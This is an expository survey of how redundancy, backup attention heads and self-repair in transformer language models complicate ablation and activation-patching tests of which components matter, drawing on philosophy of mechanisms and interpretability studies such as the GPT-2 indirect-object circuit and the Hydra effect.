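# Redundancy, backup components and self-repair as problems for difference-making tests

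## What does a difference-making test test, and how can redundancy defeat it?

A difference-making test is a way to find out which parts of a system matter for something the system does. The experimenter changes or removes a part and counts it as relevant if the behaviour changes too. Neuroscientists use the test when they damage a region of an animal's brain and look for what the animal can no longer do. Geneticists use it when they disable a gene, and researchers who study artificial neural networks use it when they switch off part of a trained model and run the model again.

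The test rests on the assumption that if you remove a part that does some work, the work stops. This assumption fails in redundant systems. Craver, Glennan and Povich give the kidneys as an example in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*. Both kidneys normally regulate the concentration of the blood plasma, but either can do it alone. Removing one therefore usually leaves the concentration unchanged, even though that kidney had been helping to regulate it.

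### Mechanisms and mutual manipulability

The vocabulary for this problem comes from philosophical work on explanation in biology and neuroscience. Craver and colleagues use "mechanism" to mean a group of entities whose organised activities and interactions produce some phenomenon. A mechanism is always a mechanism for something. For example, the roundworm *C. elegans* has a mechanism for backing away from a touch on the head, which includes touch-sensitive neurons, the neurons that drive the muscles, and the muscles. Many other parts of the worm do not belong to this mechanism. A part is constitutively relevant to a phenomenon when it belongs to the mechanism responsible for that phenomenon.

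In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver proposed establishing that relation through mutual manipulability. On this account, a part is relevant to a phenomenon if intervening on the part changes the phenomenon and intervening on the phenomenon changes the part. Testing this takes experiments in two directions. In one, the experimenter intervenes on the part and observes the whole. She may destroy one of the worm's touch-sensitive neurons, tap the head and see whether the worm still backs up, or she may stimulate the neuron with a current, without tapping the head, and see whether the worm backs up. In the other, she triggers the phenomenon by tapping the head and records whether the neuron fires.

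Each direction prevents a different mistake. Interference alone would count background conditions as components. A worm deprived of oxygen will not back up when tapped on the head, but the tap does not change its oxygen supply. Recording alone would count by-products as components. Blood flow in the brain rises when a person performs a mental task, but Craver excluded it from the mechanism because preventing the rise does not prevent the person from performing the task (quoted in Baumgartner and Casini 2025, *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*).

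That argument moves from a removal without effect to the conclusion "not a part", the step that redundancy threatens. Philosophers dispute whether the criterion permits this step. In Craver's wording, success in both directions is sufficient for relevance, and failure in both is sufficient for irrelevance. Blood flow succeeds in one direction and fails in the other, and Craver and colleagues hold that a mixed result leaves the question open. Baumgartner and Casini reply that Craver's own exclusions make sense only if the criterion is necessary as well as sufficient. They seem to be right about how Craver's text treats the blood-flow case, whatever his official formulation.

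Critics also objected that nobody can intervene on a whole without directly changing some of its parts, so the second half of the criterion requires an impossible experiment. Craver and colleagues responded by treating the phenomenon as a process that runs from an input to an output, which an experimenter engages by supplying the input. They added a matching condition, which requires the activity she imposes on the part to resemble, in kind and size, the activity she records when the phenomenon runs normally. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* argues that this revision reduces constitutive relevance to causal mediation, the relation of lying on a causal route between two events.

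The revised picture is convenient for neural networks because their inputs and outputs are easy to observe. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the search for mechanisms in these networks as a counterpart of the search in brains. It pairs this search with interventionism, the view that causal relations are best understood through what would change under manipulation.

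### The parts of a transformer

Language models are unusually good subjects for experiments of this kind. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) points out that the experimenter knows the causal structure down to the individual parameter, can read every value at once and can intervene as often as she likes. She may still not know what the parameters mean.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token's position it maintains a long list of numbers, the residual stream. The network consists of a stack of layers, and each adds to the stream twice. An attention layer comes first. It contains several attention heads side by side, and each head carries information from earlier positions to the current one. Then comes an MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron), a small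 network of neurons that works on each position separately. If z stands for the stream, a for the output of the attention layer and m for that of the MLP layer, then at layer *l*

z(*l*) = z(*l* − 1) + a(*l*) + m(*l*).

After the last layer, the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability. A component is any unit of the network that an experimenter can intervene on, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or a neuron.

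Researchers often measure a behaviour by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a particular wrong one. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They gave it sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 examples, the logit difference between the two names averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. They attributed most of this performance to a circuit, a set of connected components said to carry out a given behaviour. The circuit had 26 heads, including backup heads that took over only after the experimenters had knocked out the heads that normally did the work.

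Ablation, which replaces a component's output with some other value, remains the usual check on such claims. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tests whether a circuit is necessary by ablating it and comparing the loss of accuracy with the loss from ablating a control set. Removing any part of a network reduces its capacity somewhat, so without the control the test could overstate the circuit's importance. The control does not prevent the opposite error, in which a circuit seems unimportant because another can do the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds, in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, that structurally distinct circuits can be functionally interchangeable.

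### What goes in the removed part's place

An experimenter who ablates a component of a network has to replace its output with other values, because the later layers still require input from it. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over a set of inputs, and resample ablation with its output on some other input.

Setting a component's output to zero is an arbitrary way to represent its absence. Wang and colleagues observed that later components may depend on an earlier one's average output as a constant offset, and they found the results of zero ablation noisy. They instead replaced outputs with their averages over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names. This removed the information about which name to produce but kept the information that a name was due. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*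 (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs.

The choice of replacement value can reverse a finding. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, as it answered two-option questions about capital cities. Setting these neurons to zero cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other capital questions barely changed the margin. Those values were nearly the same on every question, typically differing by 0.12 from an average with a magnitude of about 2.5. The answer depended on this steady signal, but there was no evidence that the signal carried information specific to, say, Paris. A null result under resampling can therefore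 mean that the replacement was almost identical to the original, and not necessarily that the neurons were redundant.

Researchers often take the replacement value from one of two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", with one prompt treated as clean and the other as corrupted. Noising puts a component's value from the corrupted input into a run on the clean input, to see whether this breaks the behaviour. Denoising puts a clean value into a run on the corrupted input, to see whether this restores it. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining models that score answers, labels noising a measure of necessity and denoising a measure of sufficiency. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the same terms but warn that the two procedures are not symmetric. A component late in the network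 can pass the denoising test because its clean value already incorporates the results of earlier components. "Necessary" here means necessary given how the rest of the network responds to the change.

That response is what separates total from direct effects. Suppose an experimenter changes a component Z from its normal value z to another value z′, and Y is the output. Then

total effect = Y(Z = z′) − Y(Z = z), with everything downstream free to respond;

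direct effect = Y(Z = z′, all other components at their normal values) − Y(Z = z).

An ordinary ablation measures a component's total effect. The direct effect is also easy to measure in a transformer. Because the final stream is a sum, the experimenter can apply the unembedding to one component's contribution, with the final rescaling fixed. McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts in a model of 7 billion parameters. It would be expected to be at least as large, since an ablation also disturbs later components that relied on the missing output. They found that later attention layers compensated for the ablation, and called this the "Hydra effect".

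### Two systems in which every single removal fails

Two systems, each with one input and two parts, are enough to show how redundancy defeats a removal test. All values are 0 or 1, and removing a part means setting it to 0.

In the overdetermination system the input x switches on both parts, and either part is enough for the output: A1 = x, A2 = x, output = A1 OR A2. With x = 1 the values are:

| Removed | A1 | A2 | Output |
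|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The backup system has a primary part P and a backup B that comes on only if the input is present and P is off: P = x, B = x AND NOT P, output = P OR B. With x = 1:

| Removed | P | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| P | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both systems the output stays at 1 when any one part is removed, and falls only when the parts are removed together. An experimenter who tests the parts one at a time, and who treats a lack of effect as a lack of relevance, will conclude that neither system has any relevant parts.

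The output columns of the two tables are identical, and the outputs also match under interventions other than removal. Imposing a value p on P gives the output p OR (x AND NOT p), which reduces to p OR x, the same output as imposing p on A1. Imposing a value b on either B or A2 gives x OR b, and imposing values on both parts of either system gives the OR of the two values. An observer who watches only the output therefore cannot tell the systems apart by intervening on their parts. She has to look inside, where she will find both parts on in one system and only one on in the other.

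McGrath and colleagues use a toy model with the same structure as the backup system, but written for numbers in general. Its output is the sum of two terms. The first is a component that normally has the value u. The second is zero when the component has that value and u otherwise. Setting the component to zero leaves the output at u, so this change has a total effect of zero, although its direct effect is −u.

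The other procedures fare differently from removal. Take x = 1 as the clean input and x = 0 as the corrupted one:

| Procedure | A1 or A2 | P | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the part alone, x = 1 | no change | no change | no change |
| Supply the input and record the part | comes on | comes on | stays off |
| Force the part on, x = 0 | output comes on | output comes on | output comes on |
| Noising | no change | no change | no change |
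| Denoising | output restored | output restored | no change |
| Direct effect of removal, x = 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Denoising finds both parts of the overdetermination system on the first attempt, and Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it for components joined by an OR. For an AND, they recommend corrupting components instead, because corrupting either of two needed inputs breaks the output, while restoring only one has no effect. Yavuz found something close to an AND in two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to Scar. He overwrote 12 neurons with their values from the question about the first step alone, which reversed Llama-3.2-1B's preference on ten questions. For seven of those questions, there were pairs of smaller groups, with no neurons in common, that each reversed the preference alone, so the original answer depended on leaving both groups unchanged.

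Neither noising nor denoising can find B. Its value is 0 on both the clean and the corrupted input, so swapping it between runs changes nothing. The direct effect does identify P, since removing P while B is fixed at 0 also removes the output. But it misses A1 and A2, because removing either one makes no difference while the other is fixed at 1.

Forcing a part on is the only procedure in the table that detects all four parts. However, B never takes the value 1 while the system is intact, so a positive result establishes that B can drive the output but not that it ever does. The experiment is also hard to reconcile with Craver and colleagues' matching condition, because B has no activity to match during normal operation.

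Real components are rarely all-or-nothing, but redundancy can make graded components almost as hard to detect. Suppose two parts each add 8 to a sum. We then subtract 4 from the sum and apply the logistic function, which flattens out near 0 and 1. With both parts in place, the output is 1.00 to two decimals. With one removed it is 0.98, and with both removed it is 0.02. A researcher who keeps only components whose individual removal changes the output by, say, 0.05 will discard both. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that this is true of circuits in general, because components have continuous effects but a cut-off classes each component as either in or out. He also sees some reason for optimism, because when several components of a network push towards the same output, their contributions often add up, and removing any one of them then changes the output noticeably.

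### Four terms and two errors

Several terms describe situations of this sort, each with a different meaning. In overdetermination, two or more causes are active at once and each would suffice alone, as when two rocks strike a bottle at the same moment. In preemption, one cause produces the effect and thereby keeps a second, sufficient cause from doing so, as when one rock breaks the bottle and a second then flies through the space where it stood. Degeneracy, a term from biology, means that structurally different parts can perform the same function in some conditions and different functions in others. In self-repair, an experimenter ablates one component of a network, and other components partly restore the network's output within the same forward pass (a single run from input to output).

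The backup system is a case of preemption, and Mueller puts the backup heads of GPT-2 small and the Hydra effect in the same category. He wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He also held that in preemption a simple ablation would find the active cause and miss only the backup. The backup system is a counterexample, because removing P changes nothing. His claim holds where compensation is incomplete, as it usually is in the language models measured so far. Heimersheim and Nanda note that if a backup restores 70% of a large effect, the remaining 30% is still large enough to notice.

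A1, A2 and P are all active in the intact system, and all help to produce its output or would suffice for it, so anyone who leaves them out has misdescribed what the system is doing now. Leaving out B is a different error. B contributes nothing while P is there, so a description of the intact system's activity can omit it without saying anything false about what produced the output. But that description will mislead an engineer who deletes P expecting the behaviour to stop.

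The remedies also differ. Recording, denoising or measuring direct effects can reveal a working part without removing anything else, though none of them is reliable for every system. Recordings of normal operation don't help with B, because B is off whether x is 0 or 1 and comes on only after someone has removed P.

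## What happened when the name-mover heads of GPT-2 small were removed?

Backup components became a known problem in language models in 2022, when Wang and colleagues removed three attention heads from GPT-2 small at once. These heads had contributed more directly than any others to the right answer on a simple task, yet the model answered almost as well without them.

### The task and the circuit

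Wang and colleagues called the task indirect object identification. In the sentence about Mary and John at the store, "John" occurs twice, so the model should continue with "Mary". They generated such sentences by filling 15 templates with common first names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the right name an average probability of 49%.

A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice and writing the one left. The circuit does something close to this with seven groups of heads. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from 0, and the roles refer to the example sentence. A head "attends" to a token when it gives that token a large weight in gathering information from earlier positions.

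| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal by another route, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
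| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Support the right answer once the name movers are gone |

The groups add up to 26 heads, although the abstract that Wang and colleagues published with the ICLR 2023 conference gives 28.

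They traced the circuit backwards from the output using a method they called path patching. They ran the model on an ordinary sentence but replaced one head's output with its output on a version of the sentence containing three unrelated names. All the other heads kept their original outputs, so the change could reach the logits only directly or through the MLP layers. The logit difference fell sharply when they patched head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0, and rose sharply when they patched head 10.7 or 11.10.

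The first three of these heads, the name movers, copy the name they attend to into the output. On average they placed 0.59 of their attention on the right name, and the more attention a name received, the more they raised its logit. Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name's logit was among the five highest more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers attend to names in the same way but lower the names' logits. Wang and colleagues speculated that this limits the model's loss when it makes a confident mistake.

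Because the name movers copy whichever name they attend to, the model's answer depends on the S-inhibition heads, which supply two signals: the repeated name and the position where it first occurred. Inverting both signals changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The position signal accounted for most of the change.

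A prediction from the account also held for new sentences. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating the right name should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that did this, such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23% of cases. It did so in only 0.4% of cases when the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead. The main route through the circuit therefore has good support that does not depend on how one interprets the backup heads.

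### The knockout

Most groups contained several similar heads, so there might have been more name movers than the three already found. To check, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three together by mean ablation. The logit difference fell by only 5%, from 3.56 to roughly 3.4, although they had expected performance on the task to suffer.

Repeating the path-patching measurement on the damaged model showed that several heads that had made a slight positive contribution before the knockout were now the main contributors to the answer. Of the two negative name movers, one lowered the logit difference less than before, and the other, 10.7, now raised it. Both kinds of change therefore contributed to the recovery.

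Each name mover had a large direct effect, but removing the whole group had only a small total effect. An experimenter who measured only the total effect would have had little reason to look at these heads again.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the compensation was caused by dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step so that the network does not come to rely on any one of them. They did not test this guess, and wrote that it was unclear why the compensation happened or how it worked. They thought training was unlikely to preserve exact duplicates. They found it more plausible that components with different uses elsewhere might overlap on a narrow slice of the text a model has learned from, which biologists would call degeneracy.

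One of their side experiments fits this suggestion but doesn't prove it. They gave the model sequences of 100 random tokens, with each sequence repeated once, and found that most of the name movers and backups helped to predict the next token there too. The backups evidently have a function outside the naming task, so they do more than replace name movers that fail.

### Eight heads with different habits

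After the knockout, the heads that supported the right answer included some S-inhibition heads, which were already part of the circuit. Wang and colleagues excluded every head that belonged to another group, then kept the remaining heads whose direct effect on the logit difference, measured after the knockout, was above 2%, which left eight. They described the choice as arbitrary and added that the exact selection made little difference to how the circuit behaved.

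A head counted as a backup because of what it did after the name movers were removed, so it did not have to resemble a name mover in the intact model. Only four of the eight backups did (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10). Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attended equally to both names and copied both, which did little to favour one over the other. Head 11.2 attended more to "John" and favoured the wrong answer. Head 9.7 attended to the second "John", and Wang and colleagues describe it in one place as copying that name and in another as writing against it.

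"Backup name mover" is therefore a label for eight heads that support the answer after the name-mover heads are removed, and they may do so in different ways. Wang and colleagues write in their introduction that these heads copy names only when the regular name movers are missing, but they measured small contributions from some of them in the intact model. At least some of the eight therefore do not meet the strict definition of a dormant backup, which contributes nothing while the primary component is present.

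In 2026, three groups re-measured these heads in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues), *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues) and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu).

### Faithful, complete and minimal

If a model can still do the task after its name movers are removed, a circuit that matches the model's normal performance may still be missing relevant components. Wang and colleagues responded with three criteria for evaluating circuits.

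Let M be the whole model and C a circuit within it. F(C) is the average logit difference when C runs alone, with averages in place of the outputs of all heads outside it. K is a set of components to remove, and the sign ∖ means "without". The criteria are:

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: for every K ⊆ C, |F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)| is small.
- Minimality: for every component v in C, there is some K ⊆ C ∖ {v} for which |F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)| is large.

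The overdetermination system, whose output is A1 OR A2, shows why the second and third criteria need the set K. If F is the output when the input is on, a circuit consisting of A1 alone is faithful, because it and the whole system both give 1. But if K is A1 and is removed from both, the circuit has nothing left and gives 0, while the system still has A2 and gives 1, which shows that the circuit was missing a part.

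Minimality, by contrast, requires that a circuit contain no parts that do nothing. Suppose the circuit contains both A1 and A2. A rule based on single removals would discard both, but if A2 has already been removed, removing A1 changes the output from 1 to 0. A1 therefore belongs in the circuit because it matters in at least one situation, and the same is true of A2.

This also explains why one criterion must hold for every set of removals and the other for only some. A circuit can match the model under a thousand removals and still lack a part whose effect appears only under another. Including a part is justified if it makes a difference in at least one situation.

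The backup system, in which B comes on only when P is off, gives exactly the same results. A circuit containing only P fails the completeness test, and a circuit containing both parts passes all three tests. Wang and colleagues explained completeness informally as including all the nodes the model uses for the task. Their formula is stricter, because the circuit must also predict what the model will do when damaged. Dormant backups like B therefore count as part of the circuit, even though B is not in use while P is working.

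### How the circuit scored

The 26-head circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.46, so it reproduced 87% of the model's logit difference. For comparison, Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit that left out the backups, the negative name movers and a few of the less clear-cut heads. Its gap was 0.1, which made it the better circuit by faithfulness alone.

The full circuit did better than the simpler one on completeness under two of three search methods. A full check would require testing every subset of the circuit's 26 heads, and there are more than 67 million. Wang and colleagues instead tried random subsets, whole groups of heads, and subsets built up one head at a time to make the mismatch between circuit and model as large as possible. Under the first two methods, the full circuit stayed close to the model, while the simpler one did much worse than the model after the same removals.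 Under the third, both circuits failed badly. The full circuit's largest mismatch was 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

The subsets responsible for these failures mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret them. One subset contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Including the backup heads had therefore corrected the circuit for the removals the researchers had reason to try, but the circuit still did not capture how the model responded to some others.

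The minimality results show roughly how much each backup contributed. With only the circuit running and the three name movers knocked out, the logit difference was 2.11. Removing six of the backups one by one lowered it to 0.81. For the other two, 9.0 and 11.9, the reported sets produced a change of only 0.04, about 1% of the model's normal logit difference. Head 9.0 is one of the four backups that behave like name movers, so a head's resemblance to a primary component is a poor guide to how much it contributes after that component is removed.

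### Why single removals could not have found them

In the intact model, the backup heads had small direct effects, so there was no reason to single them out from the other minor contributors. Removing one backup at a time would not have revealed their importance, because the name movers would still have supplied the answer. The experimenters found that the backups compensated for the loss of the name movers only after removing the name movers and measuring the remaining heads again.

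Finding that combination blindly would have taken a lot of work, because GPT-2 small has 144 heads and therefore 487,344 possible sets of three, and nobody could have known in advance that three was the right number. Wang and colleagues tried one set, because path patching had already identified the name movers and the other evidence suggested that they did the same job. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that searches guided by hypotheses about function do not scale and are no longer standard practice.

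The method also finds backups only for the group that the experimenter chooses to remove. Wang and colleagues concentrated on attention heads, but a brief test of the MLP layers produced a similar pattern. Knocking out any single MLP layer after the first had little effect on the task. Knocking out all of them after the first brought the logit difference down to −1.1, so on average the model favoured the wrong name. The layers may back one another up, or removing eleven at once may damage the network too much for it to do any task. Wang and colleagues left the role of the MLP layers to future work.

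## How much of a removed layer's effect do later layers restore?

Wang and colleagues removed three heads from a small model doing one artificial task and guessed that dropout had caused the recovery. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues looked for compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They removed whole layers, one at a time, and measured how each later layer's contribution changed. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, later layers made up for about 70% of the loss.

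### Removing one layer at a time

McGrath and colleagues ran a 32-layer model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements. Each prompt gave a subject and a relation but left out the object, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the answer is "baseball". For each prompt, they tracked the logit of the token that the intact model favoured most at the end. They measured it relative to the average logit of the whole vocabulary, because raising every logit equally leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

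They first ran the intact model and measured how much each attention and MLP layer added directly to this logit. Then they applied resample ablation to one attention layer at the final token's position and repeated the measurements. Results varied from one replacement to the next, so they averaged over 15 replacements. A layer can affect only later layers, so any change in those layers' contributions was a response to the ablation.

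In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then added much more to the favoured token's logit than before. The other attention layers added almost exactly as much as in the intact model. The researchers concluded that the layers are loosely coupled and that an ablation affects only a few later layers.

The experiment also counts against the guess about dropout, since this network compensated without it. Dropout may still contribute to the compensation in GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that training might occasionally break a component accidentally, which would favour networks that could cope with the loss.

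### Adding up the response

To cover every layer and prompt, they added up the changes. Let D(c) be the amount that a component c adds directly to the favoured token's logit in the intact model, and D′(c) the amount it adds after the ablation of attention layer *k*. With a for attention layers and m for MLP layers, the compensatory response is

C(*k*) = sum over *l* > *k* of [D′(a(*l*)) − D(a(*l*))] + sum over *l* ≥ *k* of [D′(m(*l*)) − D(m(*l*))].

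The second sum starts at *k* because each MLP layer comes after the attention layer with the same number.

In an invented example, an attention layer adds 2.0 to the logit, and ablating it reduces its contribution to 0. A later attention layer then adds 0.8 more than before, and the later MLP layers subtract 0.6 less, for a compensatory response of 1.4. If the model's final rescaling stays the same, the logit falls by 0.6 instead of 2.0, so the later layers have restored 70% of the loss.

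McGrath and colleagues fitted a straight line relating compensatory response to direct effect at each attention layer. The slope was below one at every layer past the thirteenth, so compensation for removing those layers was incomplete on average. The figure of about 70% comes from the middle layers, where the response was strongest.

At layer 23 the line accounted for 92% of the variance in the response. This figure measures how closely the response followed the direct effect from one prompt to the next, not the share of the loss restored. It would be 100% even if the network always restored exactly a tenth of the loss.

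At either end of the network, we cannot usefully calculate the share of a removed attention layer's effect that later layers restore. Early attention layers have large total effects but almost no direct effect, so there is almost nothing to compare the later layers' response with. The last attention layers have few layers after them that could respond.

### MLP layers that subtract less

The compensatory response includes two kinds of change. In the Hydra effect proper, a later attention layer adds more to the logit of the token that the model favours. Late MLP layers often lower this logit, which McGrath and colleagues called "erasure". After they ablated an attention layer that was raising the logit, these MLP layers lowered it less.

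They illustrated erasure with a toy model in which one component adds x to the output and a second cancels it by adding −x. When the first is set to zero, the second also adds nothing, so the output is 0 either way. The first component therefore has no total effect, even though no other component has replaced its contribution.

Attention layers played a considerably larger part in the response after ablations early in the network. At layer 23, where compensation was most predictable, almost all of the response came from the MLP layers, and other attention layers took over very little. The 70% therefore overstates how much backup there was, if a backup is a component that does more of the removed component's work. Ahmad and colleagues go further and claim that self-repair is generally the release of an opposition already present in the intact model.

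### What the measure can miss

The 70% is also an average and does not carry over to individual components. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several families of models, using ordinary training text rather than the factual prompts McGrath and colleagues used. They calculated self-repair by subtraction. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Unlike the sum over later layers, this measure includes any contribution from the final rescaling, which they found to be substantial.

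Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and the logit sometimes rose after ablation. For some heads with large direct effects, those effects had no clear relation to the change in the logit. Rushing and Nanda concluded that late heads are not all repaired by a fixed share such as 70%. They also found that dividing self-repair by the direct effect often gave extreme, uninformative values.

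A more basic limitation is that both studies measure compensation in the logits, and a layer can change its output a great deal without changing what it adds to one token's logit. McGrath and colleagues acknowledged that layer 20 might also have been replacing information that other layers needed, which their measurements could not detect. The measurements also don't capture anything an early layer does at another token's position, because that can affect the final prediction only through later attention layers.

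Even a large direct reading may mislead if a later layer removes what an earlier one wrote. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) shows this in a four-layer transformer. Later components removed some of a first-layer head's output, but the usual calculation still treated that output as if it reached the logits intact. Ahmad and colleagues argue that such readings become less reliable with distance from the unembedding, and that this is why researchers have found compensating components only in late layers. If so, where McGrath and colleagues found compensation depends partly on where their method works.

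Removing whole layers may also hide compensation between heads. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, compared ablating single heads with ablating whole layers in small transformers. They found clear compensation for single heads, but the evidence for whole layers was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of tests. They suggest that a layer contains several heads with related functions, and that their effects on later layers may partly cancel when all the heads are removed at once.

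### Later measurements

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured changes in the whole output of each later layer instead of the logits. They skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time on ten mathematical word problems and calculated how much each later output changed relative to its normal size. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed later outputs strongly, but skipping one in the second half changed them little. The late layers still mattered for the model's predictions, so they appear to contribute to them largely independently of one another.

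McGrath and colleagues' layer 18 is just past the middle of their network, so their example fits this pattern, but their conclusion about loose coupling probably does not hold for early layers. However, Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest change on any token of any prompt, so their measure would count a layer as affected even if it responded strongly only once.

Some of the strongest interactions between layers occur without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the directions of different layers' outputs on about 100,000 tokens of text. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for outputs that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of the seven model families, the similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, so each layer tended to undo part of what the previous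 one had written. Layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way.

To test whether the second layer was responding to the first, the researchers varied how much of the first layer's output it received. Doubling that output made the second layer oppose it more strongly, and reducing it weakened the opposition almost linearly. When they removed it entirely, the similarity between the two layers' outputs became positive, meaning the second layer now wrote partly in the direction of the missing output. This reversal was strongest in earlier layers, where logit readings are least useful.

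Patrawala and colleagues caution that complete removal puts a model into a state it never reaches in normal use, and that the reversal may come from a separate process of self-repair. Cosine similarity measures direction, not amount, so their result does not show what share of the effect was restored and cannot be compared with the 70%. Correction between neighbours also cannot explain every case of compensation, because they found no such correction in GPT-2, the family in which Wang and colleagues had discovered backup heads.

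Models learn this correction during training. In OLMo 7B, an openly documented language model, it was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%. Rohweder and colleagues found that, as a smaller OLMo model trained, compensation for removed layers began in the deeper layers and settled in the middle ones. Whether compensation develops seems to depend on the structure of the training data, since it appeared in a model trained on artificial text with a nested grammar but not in one trained on text where each token depended only on the few tokens before it.

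*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) found that compensation also occurs outside language models, in models that make predictions from tables of data. The models' performance typically dropped when the experimenters skipped, repeated or swapped a layer, then recovered over the following layers. TabPFN(2.5), however, usually failed to recover from interventions in its early layers.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) adds a control that the 2023 study lacked. Later layers might react to any disturbance of a given size, whatever the removed part did. The paper therefore compares block ablations in a vision model with disturbances of equal size unrelated to what the block had computed. Compensation depended on the block's content, not on the size of the disturbance.

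### Recovery from corrupted inputs

Language models can also recover from damage to their inputs. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers without MLP layers to continue intact number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. When they corrupted some of the numbers in new sequences, the models often still produced the correct continuation of the original sequence. They also tested five pretrained models of 1 to 32 billion parameters on questions with missing, replaced or misspelled words.

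They traced the recovery by denoising at chosen positions. In the first layer of their 10-layer model, clean values had about 20 times as much effect at the corrupted positions as at the intact ones. By layers 3 and 4, counting from 0, they had more effect at the intact positions, and in late layers nearly all the effect was at the final position, where the model makes its prediction. The pretrained models showed the same general shift.

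When the 10-layer model recovered, its internal state at the final position stayed close to the state for the clean sequence (cosine similarity of about 0.95), so the recovered answers were not lucky guesses from a disrupted state. When it failed to recover, the similarity had dropped to about 0.40 by the last layer.

Garg and Beck treat recovery from corrupted input as a different problem from recovery after ablation. All of the network's components still work, and the redundancy is in the input. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, a smudge, 8 and 10 can work out the rule from the remaining numbers. This kind of recovery isn't evidence that one component can replace another.

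In one experiment, they combined the two kinds of damage by removing four, six or all eight attention heads from a single layer of a small model and testing it on corrupted sequences. Accuracy stayed close to what it had been without the removal. These models have no MLP layers, so removing all eight heads removes the layer's entire contribution. But the result is an average over the layers they tried, which could hide one that mattered a great deal. And because they measured only accuracy, we can't tell whether later layers compensated for the missing layer or the model didn't need it for this task.

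## By what means does the rest of the network compensate?

After a component is removed, the logit can recover without any other component taking over its work. The network rescales the residual stream before the output, and components that counteracted the removed one may have less to counteract. In other cases, a different head starts to supply the missing contribution.

Much of the evidence comes from Rushing and Nanda, who ablated single attention heads in GPT-2 Small and Medium, Llama-7B and several Pythia models. They ran the GPT-2 and Pythia models on a million tokens of the Pile, the Pythia models' training data, and used less text for Llama-7B. Because most heads matter on only a few tokens, they averaged self-repair over the 2% of tokens where the ablated head added most to the correct token's logit.

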